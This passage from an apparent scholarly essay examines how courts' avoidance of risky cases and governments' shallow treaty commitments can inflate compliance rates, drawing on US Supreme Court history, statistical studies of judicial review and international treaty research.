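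The justices were closely divided. They first voted five to four to dismiss the case, then held it over for a week. They split the same way again before two of the four joined the majority in sending it back to Virginia. Justice Hugo Black had a dissent printed but withdrew it. Douglas's clerk advised him not to record his own because it was more important "to maintain a front of unanimity". When the case returned in March 1956, the final vote was again five to four, so one changed vote would have brought it to a hearing. Warren had his clerk draft a dissent calling the dismissal "completely impermissible", but he never published it.

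### Holmes and the empty order

Judges seldom say publicly that they are refusing relief because they could not enforce it. The best-known exception is *Giles v. Harris* (1903). Jackson Giles, a Black man from Montgomery, Alabama, sued on behalf of himself and more than five thousand others whom officials had kept off the voting register. He asked for an order to put them on it.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that the registration system was as fraudulent as Giles said. He still refused the order, for two reasons. If the whole system was void, the Court could hardly fix it by adding more names to it. And if the white people of Alabama were determined to stop Black people from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them". Holmes thought Giles would win only "an empty form" unless the Court was ready to have its own officers supervise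 elections. He said relief from a political wrong on this scale would have to come from the people of the state or the political branches of the federal government.

So Alabama had no order to defy, and it went on excluding Black voters. Holmes's candour also showed officials elsewhere that they could do the same without much fear of the Court. This may be one reason judges usually give other explanations.

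Even so, Holmes and his colleagues may have had concerns other than enforcement. Holmes had suggested that Giles might still claim damages, which a court can award without supervising an election. Giles did so, and in 1904 the Supreme Court rejected that case too, on the ground that the Alabama court's decision rested on state law. If the justices had been troubled only by the difficulty of running Alabama's elections, they should have found the claim for money much easier to accept.

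### Remedies that asked for little

Judges who do rule against a government can still reduce the risk of defiance by asking for less. In *Brown II* (1955), the Supreme Court had to decide what segregated school districts must do. The NAACP's lawyers wanted a firm deadline, but the justices asked for "a prompt and reasonable start" and left local federal judges to see that districts admitted Black children "with all deliberate speed". They justified this by citing practical problems with buildings, transport and redrawing school districts. Seidman, in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, connects the Court's caution with its uncertain political support, since the president was not yet firmly behind civil rights and southern segregationists dominated Congress.

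In the 1963–64 school year, the tenth after *Brown*, only about 1.2% of Black pupils in the eleven states of the former Confederacy attended school with any white pupils. Many districts were under no court order because nobody had sued them. Others had a judge's approval to desegregate one grade a year, and were complying in full if they did so. A researcher could therefore have found a fairly high compliance rate in a region where nearly every Black child still went to a segregated school.

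In 1964 the Supreme Court declared that the time for "mere 'deliberate speed'" had run out. By 1972–73 the share of Black children in the South who attended school with white children had risen to about 91%. Firmer orders cannot alone explain the rise, because by then Congress had also allowed the federal government to withhold money from segregated districts. It is also unclear whether firm orders would have worked in 1955. The Court took a hard line in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), when it refused to let violent opposition delay desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, but President Eisenhower had already sent soldiers there to protect Black pupils.

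A more recent case shows that the effect of a court order can depend heavily on a single verb. In March 2025 the US government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Maryland resident, to El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden his removal there. The government admitted an error, but El Salvador was holding him in prison. Paula Xinis, a federal trial judge, ordered officials to "facilitate and effectuate" his return by a fixed deadline.

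On 10 April the Supreme Court agreed, with no recorded dissent, that the government had to "facilitate" Kilmar Abrego Garcia's release. It said that the word "effectuate" in Judge Paula Xinis's order was unclear and might exceed her authority, and told her to clarify the order with due regard for the executive's role in foreign affairs. Her deadline had already passed, and the justices did not set another. The administration argued that it only had to remove domestic obstacles if El Salvador chose to let him go. Xinis and a federal appeals court rejected that reading. In June the administration brought him back to face criminal charges.

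A researcher could classify this as compliance after eight weeks, as eight weeks of disguised defiance, or as neither, if officials brought him back for reasons of their own. The justices had a respectable legal reason for choosing the weaker verb, since an American court cannot give orders to El Salvador. But that verb also made it much harder to show that the administration was disobeying them.

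### Why judges might prefer a vague order

Earlier research had found that officials are less likely to carry out vague judicial opinions than clear ones. In *The Value of Vagueness*, Staton and Vanberg (2008) ask why judges would then write vaguely. They answer in part that judges may not know which policy will work and so leave the details to officials, much as a legislature does when it delegates to an agency.

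Defiance of a clear order exposes the court's weakness, but clarity also puts pressure on officials because the public can see whether they have obeyed. Judges who think this pressure will force officials to comply should therefore write clearly, while those who expect officials to resist anyway have a reason to be vague.

To illustrate the trade-off in the threshold model with invented numbers, suppose a court gains 1 from an obeyed order and loses 4 from open defiance, like the timid court in the earlier table. A clear order has a 70% chance of obedience, so it is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, and the judges will not issue it. A vague order has only a 50% chance of obedience, but few people would recognise a refusal, so the court loses only 0.5 from each one. The vague order is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the judges issue it.

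If a court issued a hundred vague orders, officials would carry out fifty and evade fifty. Outsiders who recognised only ten of the evasions would calculate a compliance rate of 90%. With a hundred clear orders, the rate would be 70%, but officials would carry out twenty more orders.

This assumes that researchers give officials the benefit of the doubt when an order is vague. Researchers who do the opposite will underestimate compliance with vague orders. Either way, their figures will partly reflect how clearly the judges wrote their orders.

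### Bickel's passive virtues and their critics

Alexander Bickel, a legal scholar who had clerked for Justice Frankfurter while the Supreme Court was considering *Brown*, thought judges were right to avoid some rulings. In a 1961 essay and his book *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), he called the techniques for doing so the passive virtues. In *The Active Vices*, Johnson (2023) describes the idea as an attempt to explain and justify the Court's power to control its docket.

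Judges who strike down a law override elected representatives. Bickel thought they could justify this when they protected a lasting principle against a temporary majority, but that no court could survive if it enforced every principle immediately, whatever the consequences. As Seidman reconstructs the argument, the Court could stay principled in the cases it decided only by paying some attention to politics when it chose which ones to decide. In *Naim*, upholding Virginia's ban on interracial marriage would have given the ban the Court's approval, and striking it down might have endangered *Brown*. By declining to decide the case, the justices kept the principle intact for a better moment. On this view they were right in *Brown*, *Brown II* and *Naim*.

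Gerald Gunther, another constitutional scholar, replied in 1964 with *The Subtle Vices of the "Passive Virtues"*. He mocked Bickel for demanding complete devotion to principle only one-fifth of the time. He argued that the rules on which cases a court must hear are law too, so judges who bend them to avoid trouble sacrifice law to expediency. Dorf summarises the objection as saying that deciding not to decide is still a decision, "and all the worse for its covert nature". For Ham Say Naim, the dismissal had the same effect as a judgment upholding the ban. Herbert Wechsler, a scholar who wanted courts to rest their decisions on neutral principles, had already called the dismissal "wholly without basis in the law".

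Seidman adds that Bickel's strategy works only if the public pays more attention to the cases a court decides than to those it declines, and that Bickel could not admit this without undermining the strategy. People who calculate compliance rates also overlook the dismissals.

Judges may also improve their record by looking for easy cases. Gilbert and Guim (2021), in *Active Virtues*, argue that courts seek out "unity" cases, in which the law and popular opinion agree, to build support that divisive cases deplete. India's Supreme Court, for example, turned a newspaper article into a petition and then issued a popular decision on bonded labour.

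If the middling court in the earlier table issued twenty more such orders and the government obeyed them all, the court's compliance rate would rise from 75% to 82%, even though the government would be no more willing to obey the other fifty. Gilbert and Guim are careful about motive, however. They acknowledge that in one of their US examples, *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections* (1966), which struck down state poll taxes, the Supreme Court had no choice about taking the case.

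Leah Litman, a law professor at the University of Michigan, has made the latest attack on Bickel's idea. In an interview with Michigan Law about her forthcoming paper *The Passive Vices*, she defines these vices as occasions when passivity has significant downsides that Bickel "either overlooked or undervalued". She means cases in which the current Supreme Court, in the name of deference to the executive, disturbs a lower court's ruling against the Trump administration without finally deciding who is right. Her examples include rulings that had stopped the administration from cancelling foreign aid and medical research grants, and others on immigration stops in Los Angeles.

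Litman also thinks it very plausible that the purpose of this passivity is to enable the administration. By purpose she means what the Court's conduct is well suited to achieve, whatever the individual justices intend. Her explanation differs from that of a frightened court, but the effect on a compliance rate could be the same. Once the justices pause an order, officials no longer have to obey it, so a later refusal does not count as noncompliance. *Trump v. CASA* (2025) also reduced the number of orders that officials could defy, by limiting judges' power to block a policy for people who had not sued.

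### How far motives can be proved

Frankfurter's memorandum is unusually direct evidence, but it can still be read in more than one way. Dorr thinks Frankfurter wanted judges to strike down fewer laws in general and presented this as a moral duty to defend *Brown*. Frankfurter also believed that *Brown* applied only to education, and privately urged the judge Learned Hand to say nothing that people could quote as extending it to marriage. He may have emphasised the political danger because it was the argument most likely to win over colleagues who disagreed with him about the law, whereas judges are usually suspected of using legal arguments to hide political fears.

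The Court's official explanation also has defenders. Schoff, who reports that most scholars see the ruling as expedient or worse, cites Mark Strasser's suggestion that the justices may really have wanted to know whether either spouse was legally resident in Virginia when they married. The Virginia judges replied that the couple had left the state to evade its law but said little about where the husband was legally resident at the time, so Strasser's question was reasonable. But if the justices thought the answer mattered, it is odd that they gave up as soon as Virginia refused to provide it.

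Burton, one of the five who voted to dismiss, proposed his own legal theory about Virginia's right to refuse to recognize some marriages, and the theory confused the clerks who tried to work it out. Evidence of what Frankfurter wanted therefore doesn't show what all five wanted.

Judges may also avoid a ruling because they agree with the government. In *The Supreme Court's Current Dilemma*, Sunstein discusses three common readings of the Court's recent restraint: agreement with the government, cowardice, and a sincere view of the law. Judges may also avoid a ruling because they are short of time. In January 1956, while *Naim* was still pending, Frankfurter wrote to Warren that even the greatest justices in history could not do justice to the number of cases then reaching the Court.

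A narrow ruling can also have an innocent explanation. The New Republic's reviewer points out that nine judges may agree on a result but not on a general rule. A narrow ruling can still significantly restrict a powerful agency. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court declined to say whether the physical coercion of terrorism suspects could ever be lawful, but it held that the security service, which considered the matter vital, could not use coercion without authority from the legislature.

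Comparing cases can rule out some of these explanations. Schoff notes that while the Supreme Court was avoiding cases on interracial marriage, it struck down segregation on beaches, golf courses and local transport in brief unsigned opinions with almost no explanation. It could have found time for a marriage case too, and it was not generally reluctant to extend *Brown* beyond schools. That makes fear of the reaction a more likely explanation, although the justices may also have thought that states had more authority over marriage than over public facilities.

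The eventual decision in *Loving* is only limited evidence that the justices already believed in 1955 that bans on interracial marriage were unconstitutional and waited until it was safe to say so. By the time of the ruling, Frankfurter had retired, Congress had passed major civil rights laws, and the number of states with such bans had fallen from twenty-nine to sixteen. The decision may instead reflect changes in the Court since 1955.

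Archives also have gaps. Dorr had access to the papers of six of the nine justices, and only three of those collections contained the books in which the justices recorded votes. Some people also remove papers, as Frankfurter did when he took many of his own letters from Holmes's files shortly after Holmes died.

Judges' fear matters to the question of whether a court is weak, but a researcher can tell whether a compliance rate is misleading without establishing that judges were afraid. The distortion depends on how the government would have responded to orders in the cases that judges avoided. If judges turn away cases purely to save time, and governments would have defied orders in those cases no more often than in the rest, the rate is a fair guide to how the government would have treated the missing orders. If judges turn away cases because they agree with the government, and these happen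 to be the cases it cares about most, the rate will be too high even though nobody was afraid.

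## Statistical studies of rulings that were never made

The justices' papers help explain why the US Supreme Court avoided *Naim v. Naim*, but they don't show how often it avoids such cases. Avoided rulings are hard to count because they leave little trace. The Court receives more than 8,000 petitions a year and usually agrees to hear fewer than 100, which the justices choose by secret vote. Even a complete list of petitions would omit people who never filed because they expected to fail.

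Some political scientists have avoided part of this problem by studying laws instead of cases. They list the statutes Congress passed in some period and check, for each year, whether the Supreme Court heard a challenge to each statute and whether it struck the statute down. A law the Court never reviewed stays in the data, with every year recorded as one without a review. For this one type of government action, the result is a nearly complete list of the occasions on which the Court could have objected. Researchers can then test whether the Court leaves laws alone more often when it has reason to fear Congress.

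Most research still starts from decided cases. Hall and Ura (2015), in *Judicial Majoritarianism*, object that such cases are not a random sample, so studies that rely on them may underestimate outside influence on the Court. Vladeck (2023), in *Selection Bias in Supreme Court Analyses*, complains that statistical claims about divisions among the justices repeatedly fail to account for their near-total control over which cases they decide. Johnson's data support this criticism, since the justices seem more polarised in the cases they choose for full decision than in the orders they issue without full argument (the shadow docket).

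### How far decided cases can mislead

During the twentieth century, the federal appeals courts reversed the lower court in roughly 30% of their published decisions, while the Supreme Court reversed in about 60% of its cases. In *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, Kastellec and Lax (2008) think this is probably because the justices pick cases in order to reverse them, while appeals judges hear many routine cases. They doubt that the justices are simply more inclined to reverse.

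To find out how large the resulting errors could be, Kastellec and Lax simulated a Supreme Court whose views they knew. They started with a random sample of appeals court decisions on police searches and copied it ten times to make a pool of 12,610 cases. They decided how much weight the Court gave to each fact, such as whether the police had a warrant, and used those weights, with an element of chance, to generate the Court's preferred result in every case. The Court then heard 300 cases, about 120 chosen by a deliberate strategy and the rest at random. They estimated the Court's views from those 300 cases alone and predicted what it would have wanted in all the others. They repeated this a thousand times for each strategy.

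Even if the lower courts had reached the result the Court wanted every time, a researcher relying on the predictions would have wrongly counted them as disobedient in about 19% of cases when the Court chose its cases at random, because the facts never settle a case completely. The error was similar, at 18%, when the Court chose close cases. It rose to about 30% when the Court chose cases that came out the opposite way from what the facts suggested, and to 53% when it chose only those with a surprising liberal result. In the worst runs it reached 72%. Guessing "conservative" every time would have been wrong in only 25% of cases.

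The researcher would also have misjudged what the Court cared about. In the full pool, the search being of a home lowered the chance that the Court would uphold it by about 40 percentage points. Estimates from the surprising cases typically showed a slight increase instead.

In these simulations, selection made obedient courts look disobedient, the opposite of what happened in Carrubba and Gabel's example. Kastellec and Lax add that the same method could lead researchers to mistake real disobedience for compliance. So selection does not always make a court's record look better than it is, and a court that seeks out odd or contentious cases may end up with a worse record than it deserves.

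The simulations show how large the bias can be under strategies that Kastellec and Lax invented, not how large it is in practice. But more than half of the 300 cases were random, which made the test lenient. One possible remedy they mention is tracking statutes instead of cases.

### The 1994 elections

Anna Harvey and Barry Friedman used that method in *Pulling Punches* (2006), which covers every law Congress enacted between 1987 and 2000. The Supreme Court under Chief Justice William Rehnquist leaned conservative in those years, while Democrats controlled Congress until Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections. If the justices had been sparing liberal laws because they feared how a Democratic Congress would react, they should have become more willing to strike them down after the Republicans took control.

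Harvey and Friedman estimated that the elections raised the chance of the Court striking down a liberal law by 47% to 288%. The range is wide because political scientists disagree about whose support a bill needs in Congress, and each model of Congress produces a different estimate. They wrote that no earlier study had found that Congress constrained the Court's constitutional rulings, and they blamed selection bias.

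These percentages come from very few rulings. The Court reviewed 42 of the more than 3,700 laws in their data and struck down 22. In one comparison that Hall and Ura cite, the chance of a law being struck down rose from 0.00036 to 0.00137 when Congress no longer constrained the Court. (These are presumably chances per year, since 22 laws out of 3,700 is about 0.6%.) The chance nearly quadrupled, but the increase is only about one extra law in a thousand.

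A second study, Harvey and Friedman's *Ducking trouble* (2009), examined which laws the Court agreed to review. According to Hall and Ura, it found that the Court was less likely to hear a challenge when Congress was in a position to constrain it, and that the effect was stronger for landmark laws. If this is right, the Court exercises some of its caution when it chooses cases, before there is any ruling to study.

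The main weakness of this work is the short period it covers. The comparison in *Pulling Punches* depends on a single election, and anything else that made the Court bolder in the mid-1990s could have produced the same jump.

### The evidence against congressional constraint

Segal and Westerland (2005), in *The Supreme Court, Congress, and Judicial Review*, had already proposed such an alternative in response to an early version of Harvey and Friedman's argument. They counted the federal laws the Court struck down each term from 1949 to 2001. They placed the president, Congress and the median justice, whose vote normally decides a case, on a single scale from liberal to conservative. If the justices feared Congress, they should have struck down fewer laws when they were further from it on this scale.

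Segal and Westerland found that the Court's distance from either Congress or the president had no significant effect on how many federal laws it struck down. The Court struck down more when it was moving to the right. Their model gives a 72% chance that the Court would strike down no federal laws in a term after the largest leftward move in their data, and a 66% chance that it would strike down three or more after the largest rightward move.

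They also doubted that 1994 had changed the Court's position much. The distance between the Court and Congress fell from 0.50 to 0.37 on their scale, which was still above the average of 0.32 for the whole period. By 2001 it had risen to 0.46, yet the Court had not become more restrained. They thought Clarence Thomas's arrival on the Court in 1991 mattered more, because it gave the conservatives a fifth vote for striking down laws.

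Their null result is fairly informative about 1994. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that, even at the favourable end of the margin of error, the narrower gap would have raised the yearly count by only about 15%, well below Harvey and Friedman's lowest estimate.

It is tempting to put the disagreement down to selection bias, but I don't think that can be the main reason.

 A yearly count does register avoidance, because a law that the Court declines to review is not struck down that year. Three other differences seem to matter more:

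- **Which laws they counted.** Segal and Westerland added liberal and conservative laws together. A Republican Congress gave a conservative Court less to fear when it struck down liberal laws, but no new reason to strike down conservative ones, so the total could hide part of the effect. A yearly total also ignores how many vulnerable laws were on the books.
- **How they measured Congress.** Segal and Westerland used the midpoint between the House and the Senate. Harvey and Friedman tried several models of who controls legislation, and their highest estimate is six times their lowest.
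- **The period.** Fourteen years cannot easily separate the effect of the 1994 elections from that of a new conservative majority on the Court. Half a century offers more variation, but it combines Courts that may have behaved quite differently.

Researchers also disagree about whether the justices have much to fear from Congress, which can cut the Court's budget, remove some of its jurisdiction, change its size or impeach its members, but rarely does. Segal and Westerland cite a count of 569 occasions between 1953 and 1990 on which the Court struck down a federal or state law or an executive order. Members of Congress made no attempt to override the Court in 444 of these cases, and passed only 41 override bills. Like a high rate of compliance, this low rate of retaliation is ambiguous. The threat may be empty, or retaliation may be rare because the justices take such care not to provoke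 it, an explanation Segal and Westerland quote from the political scientist Jim Rogers, who compares retaliation to nuclear war.

Ryan Owens later tested the choice of cases directly, using 542 petitions from the 1953–93 terms that had reached the discuss list, the shortlist the justices talk about in conference. He found no sign that Congress or the president influenced which petitions the justices voted to hear. Hall and Ura credit him with using individual votes and allowing for the features of each case, but note that a petition reaches the list only after a litigant has sued and appealed, and after clerks and justices have picked it out. If any of these people had already dropped the cases that risked conflict with Congress or the president, Owens's sample would have contained few for the justices to avoid.

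The sceptics' own later work suggests the opposite. According to Hall and Ura, a 2011 study by Segal and Westerland, with Stefanie Lindquist, linked the Court's treatment of federal laws to its ideological distance from Congress.

### Sixty years of important laws

Hall and Ura wanted to track statutes without including thousands of minor laws that nobody would think of challenging. They took laws that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* mentioned in their reviews of each congressional session from 1949 to 2008, and dropped those without recorded individual votes in Congress. That left 260 laws, which the Court reviewed 122 times and struck down, at least in part, 51 times.

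For each year a law was in force, they estimated how likely that year's Congress was to support it. They used the original vote to estimate how support varied with members' ideology, then applied this pattern to the sitting lawmaker whose agreement would be hardest to win among those needed to pass the law. A law's estimated support could therefore fall over time without another vote.

The Court was more likely to strike down laws that Congress no longer favoured. In the year after enactment, the chance was about 3.5% for a law with low support in Congress and 1.7% for one with high support. Nearly all of this difference came from the Court's choice of cases. As support rose from its lowest to its highest level, the chance of the Court hearing a challenge fell from 9% to 3%. Once the Court agreed to hear a challenge, support made no detectable difference to the result.

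This is strong evidence that studying only decided cases can miss avoidance. A researcher who looked only at the 122 challenges would have seen a Court that struck down important laws 42% of the time and seemed to ignore Congress. But the estimate for the final ruling is imprecise, so Hall and Ura cannot exclude some congressional influence at that stage too.

Hall and Ura then tested whether the justices were holding back or simply agreed with Congress. If agreement were the reason the Court avoided well-supported laws, the pattern should have been strongest where the justices and lawmakers had similar views of a law, but they found no evidence of this. The Court avoided well-supported laws only when it was ideologically distant from Congress as a whole, and so had more reason to expect a hostile response. The difference was statistically significant, though not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.03,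 one-sided test). Distance from the president had no effect.

The study's main weakness is that it does not show who avoided the rulings. Hall and Ura assume that if the justices wanted to strike down a law, somebody would bring them a suitable case. They admit that litigants and lower courts may be responsible for some of the pattern, and Owens's results make this more plausible. This uncertainty matters less for the compliance rate, because a missing case distorts the rate in the same way whether a plaintiff or a justice dropped it.

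More seriously, none of these studies measures how the government would have responded to the missing rulings. They show that the Court's record probably contains too few rulings against laws that Congress strongly supports, but they don't show that officials would have defied such rulings. Officials might have obeyed them while Congress retaliated in some other way, such as by cutting the Court's budget.

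### Who has to carry out the ruling

Comparing rulings that depend on different people to carry them out can help separate fear of defiance from fear of Congress in general. In *The Semiconstrained Court*, Hall (2014) distinguishes "vertical" cases, which concern criminal or civil liability, from "lateral" ones, which include cases about schools and government agencies. If the justices rule that prosecutors may not use some piece of evidence, trial judges can exclude it on their own, whereas a ruling against prayers in public schools requires teachers and school boards to change what they do.

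Hall tested whether public opinion and the views of elected politicians affected how liberal or conservative the Court's final decisions were, and whether they affected its willingness to strike down federal laws. In both tests, these outside pressures mattered most in important lateral cases. The justices were relatively free of them in vertical cases and had little public opposition to worry about in unimportant ones.

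This supports the selection effect because the justices seem to be most cautious where officials could most easily defy them. Congress can cut the Court's budget after either a vertical or a lateral ruling, so a general fear of retaliation would not explain the difference.

But the result also limits how widely the selection effect applies. In *The Supreme Court is constrained by public opinion* (2014), a summary of the research for a wider audience, Hall concludes that constraint is significant in only a small part of the docket. Lower courts rarely defy the Supreme Court, and if the justices are not avoiding vertical cases for fear of defiance, the compliance rate in those cases needs little correction.

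A compliance rate that combines vertical and lateral rulings can be misleading. Suppose the Court issues ninety vertical rulings, of which lower courts follow eighty-eight, and ten carefully chosen lateral rulings, of which officials carry out nine. The overall compliance rate is 97%. That rate describes lower courts' behavior fairly well, but it is very weak evidence of how officials would respond if the Court took on the lateral cases it has been avoiding.

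Hall's tests have the usual problem of covering only cases the Court decided. If the justices had already turned away the riskiest lateral cases, he would have underestimated their caution. Vertical and lateral cases also differ in subject, so the justices may have followed public opinion on schools for reasons unrelated to enforcement. His findings are somewhat hard to reconcile with his later work with Ura, which found no influence once the Court had accepted a case. But the two studies measure different pressures, since the earlier one uses the general public mood and the ideology of Congress, and the later one uses support for a particular law.

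### Laws passed in the hope of a cautious court

Studies that follow statutes from enactment take the laws as given, but lawmakers who know that a court is cautious may pass laws they would otherwise have dropped. Schroeder explores this possibility in *Pushing boundaries*, a study of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In 2008, for example, German lawmakers allowed the police to secretly monitor suspects' online activities, although the court had struck down a nearly identical state law months earlier and constitutional lawyers had warned them that it would do the same again.

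In Schroeder's model, some lawmakers would obey an unfavourable ruling and others would evade it, and the court cannot tell which it is facing. The court gains *a* by upholding a constitutional law, loses *a* if an unconstitutional one stays in force, and loses a further *k* if lawmakers evade its ruling. It is therefore willing to strike down an unconstitutional law only if the chance of evasion is at most *a*/(*a* + *k*), which is the threshold model stated in terms of defiance instead of obedience.

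When a bill is probably unconstitutional, lawmakers who would evade a ruling pass it anyway, while those who would obey sometimes drop it. The court therefore treats passage as a sign that the lawmakers would defy a ruling, and it lets some unconstitutional laws stand. This gives obedient lawmakers a reason to bluff by passing the bill too. They do so with probability ek/(a(1 − e)), where e is the chance that the lawmakers would evade a ruling, k is the court's loss if a ruling is evaded, and a is its gain if a ruling is obeyed. With e at 10%, obedient lawmakers pass such a bill 11% of the time if k equals a, but 44% of the time if k is four times a. The more the court fears defiance, the more doubtful laws it will face from lawmakers who would have obeyed it.

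Above a certain point, the court also stops responding to how likely a law is to be unconstitutional. Let b be what obedient lawmakers gain from keeping the law and c what they lose if the court strikes it down. Once the chance that the law is unconstitutional exceeds b/(b + c), the court's overall strike rate stays at b/(b + c). If b and c are equal, the court will strike down only half of the laws that have a 90% chance of being unconstitutional.

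Schroeder tested the model on 417 provisions of German federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015 and later reviewed by the court, which struck down 213 of them. To find laws passed despite a credible warning, he searched the final parliamentary debates for members who called a provision unconstitutional. He took this objection more seriously when it came from members of the governing parties, because they embarrass their own side by raising it, while opposition members have an obvious motive to do so.

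The court was about 10 percentage points more likely to strike down a provision if only the opposition had objected than if nobody had. If members of the governing parties had objected too, the likelihood was about 21 points lower than when the opposition objected alone, even though one would expect their objections to raise it. Schroeder interprets this as the court backing away from lawmakers who had shown that they would not let the constitution stop them.

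The result depends on only 34 provisions to which governing members had objected, and in one of the study's two main models the estimate is not clearly different from zero. The government that had ignored its own members was still in office at the time of the ruling in only 18 instances, so in many of the others it is less obvious whom the judges had to fear. Some objections may also have been wrong. For example, more than 100 governing members once claimed that limits on compensation for property expropriated in eastern Germany were unconstitutional, and the court upheld the limits. All 417 provisions in the study had reached the court, so it leaves out any doubtful laws that nobody challenged.

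Studies that follow statutes from enactment also miss unconstitutional bills that lawmakers drop for fear of a court. Blackstone (2009), in *Anticipation and Retaliation*, tested whether the US Congress refrains from passing laws because it expects the Supreme Court to object, and found little evidence that it does. This makes it less likely that such restraint explains why the Court strikes down so few federal laws. But lawmakers who expect an objection can also reword a bill and still pass it, and a count of enacted laws would not reveal the change.

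## High treaty compliance and undemanding obligations

Governments write the treaties that bind them and can refuse to sign any they dislike, whereas lawmakers who reword a bill to satisfy a court are adapting to rules they cannot easily change. Governments can therefore achieve a high compliance rate by promising little more than they already intended to do. In the 1990s, scholars of international relations argued over whether this explained the high compliance with many treaties, and whether treaties need punishments to work.

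In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials have little time to reassess the advantages and disadvantages of each commitment, so they usually follow the existing rule. Anyone in a ministry who proposes breaking it must work hard to persuade others. A treaty also binds only the states that consent to it, so governments can negotiate terms that suit them.

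Chayes and Chayes thought that when states fail to comply with a treaty, they have often not decided to cheat. The treaty may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or the economy may have changed in ways nobody could control. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use, so governments seldom impose them. Scholars who shared this outlook, later known as the managerial school, recommended clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state was doing.

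Chayes and Chayes thought nobody could measure compliance. They asked, for example, how a researcher would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their working assumption was that states tend to comply, which they found useful for studying how to improve treaties. Other members of the school were more willing to treat good compliance as a finding and to conclude that future treaties could also do without much enforcement.

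### Depth of cooperation

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to that conclusion with the sharpest statement of the selection argument. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, they accepted that compliance was generally good and that enforcement had played little part in it. But they disputed what this implied, and used a story about school orchestras to explain why.

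States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect its members to keep breaking, so high compliance may reflect undemanding obligations. Counting mistakes at school concerts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets have done any harm. She compares concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, with concerts in a district that made no cuts, and finds about equally few mistakes in both. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

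Downs and his co-authors use the term "depth of cooperation" for how demanding a treaty is. In principle, depth is the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that a treaty captures. Because this share is hard to measure, they instead use how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating what states would have done from their conduct at the time of signing or from the trend before it.

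How demanding a treaty looks can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a country's emissions are already falling by 3% a year when it signs a treaty to cut them by 10% over five years. The cut looks fairly deep compared with emissions in the year of signing, but it requires no change from the existing trend, which would have reduced emissions by 14% anyway.

### Why deeper treaties need more enforcement

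The argument about enforcement concerns treaties in which each government wants the others to keep the rules but would gain by breaking them itself. Let G be what a government gains by cheating for one period while its partner still cooperates. Let L be what it loses in each later period if the partner retaliates by withdrawing cooperation, and let δ be the weight it gives to each period relative to the one before. If the retaliation lasts n periods, cheating does not pay as long as

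G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

A deeper treaty increases L, because the government has more cooperation to lose, but it increases G faster, so the partner must threaten longer retaliation. In Downs and colleagues' example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty, and δ is 0.95. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Even permanent retaliation, which brings the sum in brackets to 19, cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

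These figures depend on the chosen payoffs, but they show how compliance can be excellent without enforcement. Governments that are unwilling to punish one another can sustain only shallow treaties, so they write shallow ones. A researcher who sees states keep these treaties without any threat of punishment may wrongly expect them to keep a much more demanding treaty without one.

Some rules need no enforcement, even if they change conduct a great deal. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of procedures for bank transfers between countries. Governments may disagree about which procedure to adopt, but once they settle on one, nobody gains by departing from it. Downs and his co-authors had admitted in 1996 that their argument "fizzles" if most important treaties are like this. They also saw no easy way to find out whether most are, since researchers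 cannot directly observe what governments would gain by cheating.

### Evidence from arms, trade and pollution

They looked instead at whether deep treaties without enforcement were as rare as their theory predicted. Many arms control agreements were indeed shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers, but the United States was not building any more and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. The later SALT II treaty required cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

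The treaties from the end of the Cold War fit the theory less well. One eliminated a class of missiles in Europe, and another cut strategic warheads by about 40%, with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This is a fair reply about the strategic cuts, but it is less convincing for the missile treaty, which dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

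On the environment, they cite research concluding that the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mostly codified reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. Most of the cuts made by the time of that research came before ratification. But governments and companies may have acted early because they expected the treaty, which makes the timing weaker evidence than it looks.

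Trade offers a better test, because the same group of states made its rules more demanding over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the losing side in a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose members could block a ruling only by unanimous agreement. Downs later found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. Both cases suggest that governments think demanding rules need enforcement. They don't prove that the rules would have failed without it, because governments chose the rules and the enforcement together.

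Demanding rules can also achieve high compliance, as they did with oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited oil discharges from tankers at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and left less room for cargo. Compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The managerial school credited openness for this success, while Downs and colleagues stress the detentions. Both probably mattered, since a port can punish only the violations it can detect.

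### Easy rules and easy cases

A cautious court raises its compliance rate by choosing easy cases, even if the rules are demanding and often broken. States also raise compliance rates when they negotiate a shallow treaty, because its rules are easy to follow and may seldom be broken.

Whaling is the standard example of an easy rule. Raustiala (2000) writes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that for most of the history of the whaling treaties, the total quota roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect. Chayes and Chayes themselves noted that the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures, so some of the apparent compliance with even this undemanding rule probably concealed violations.

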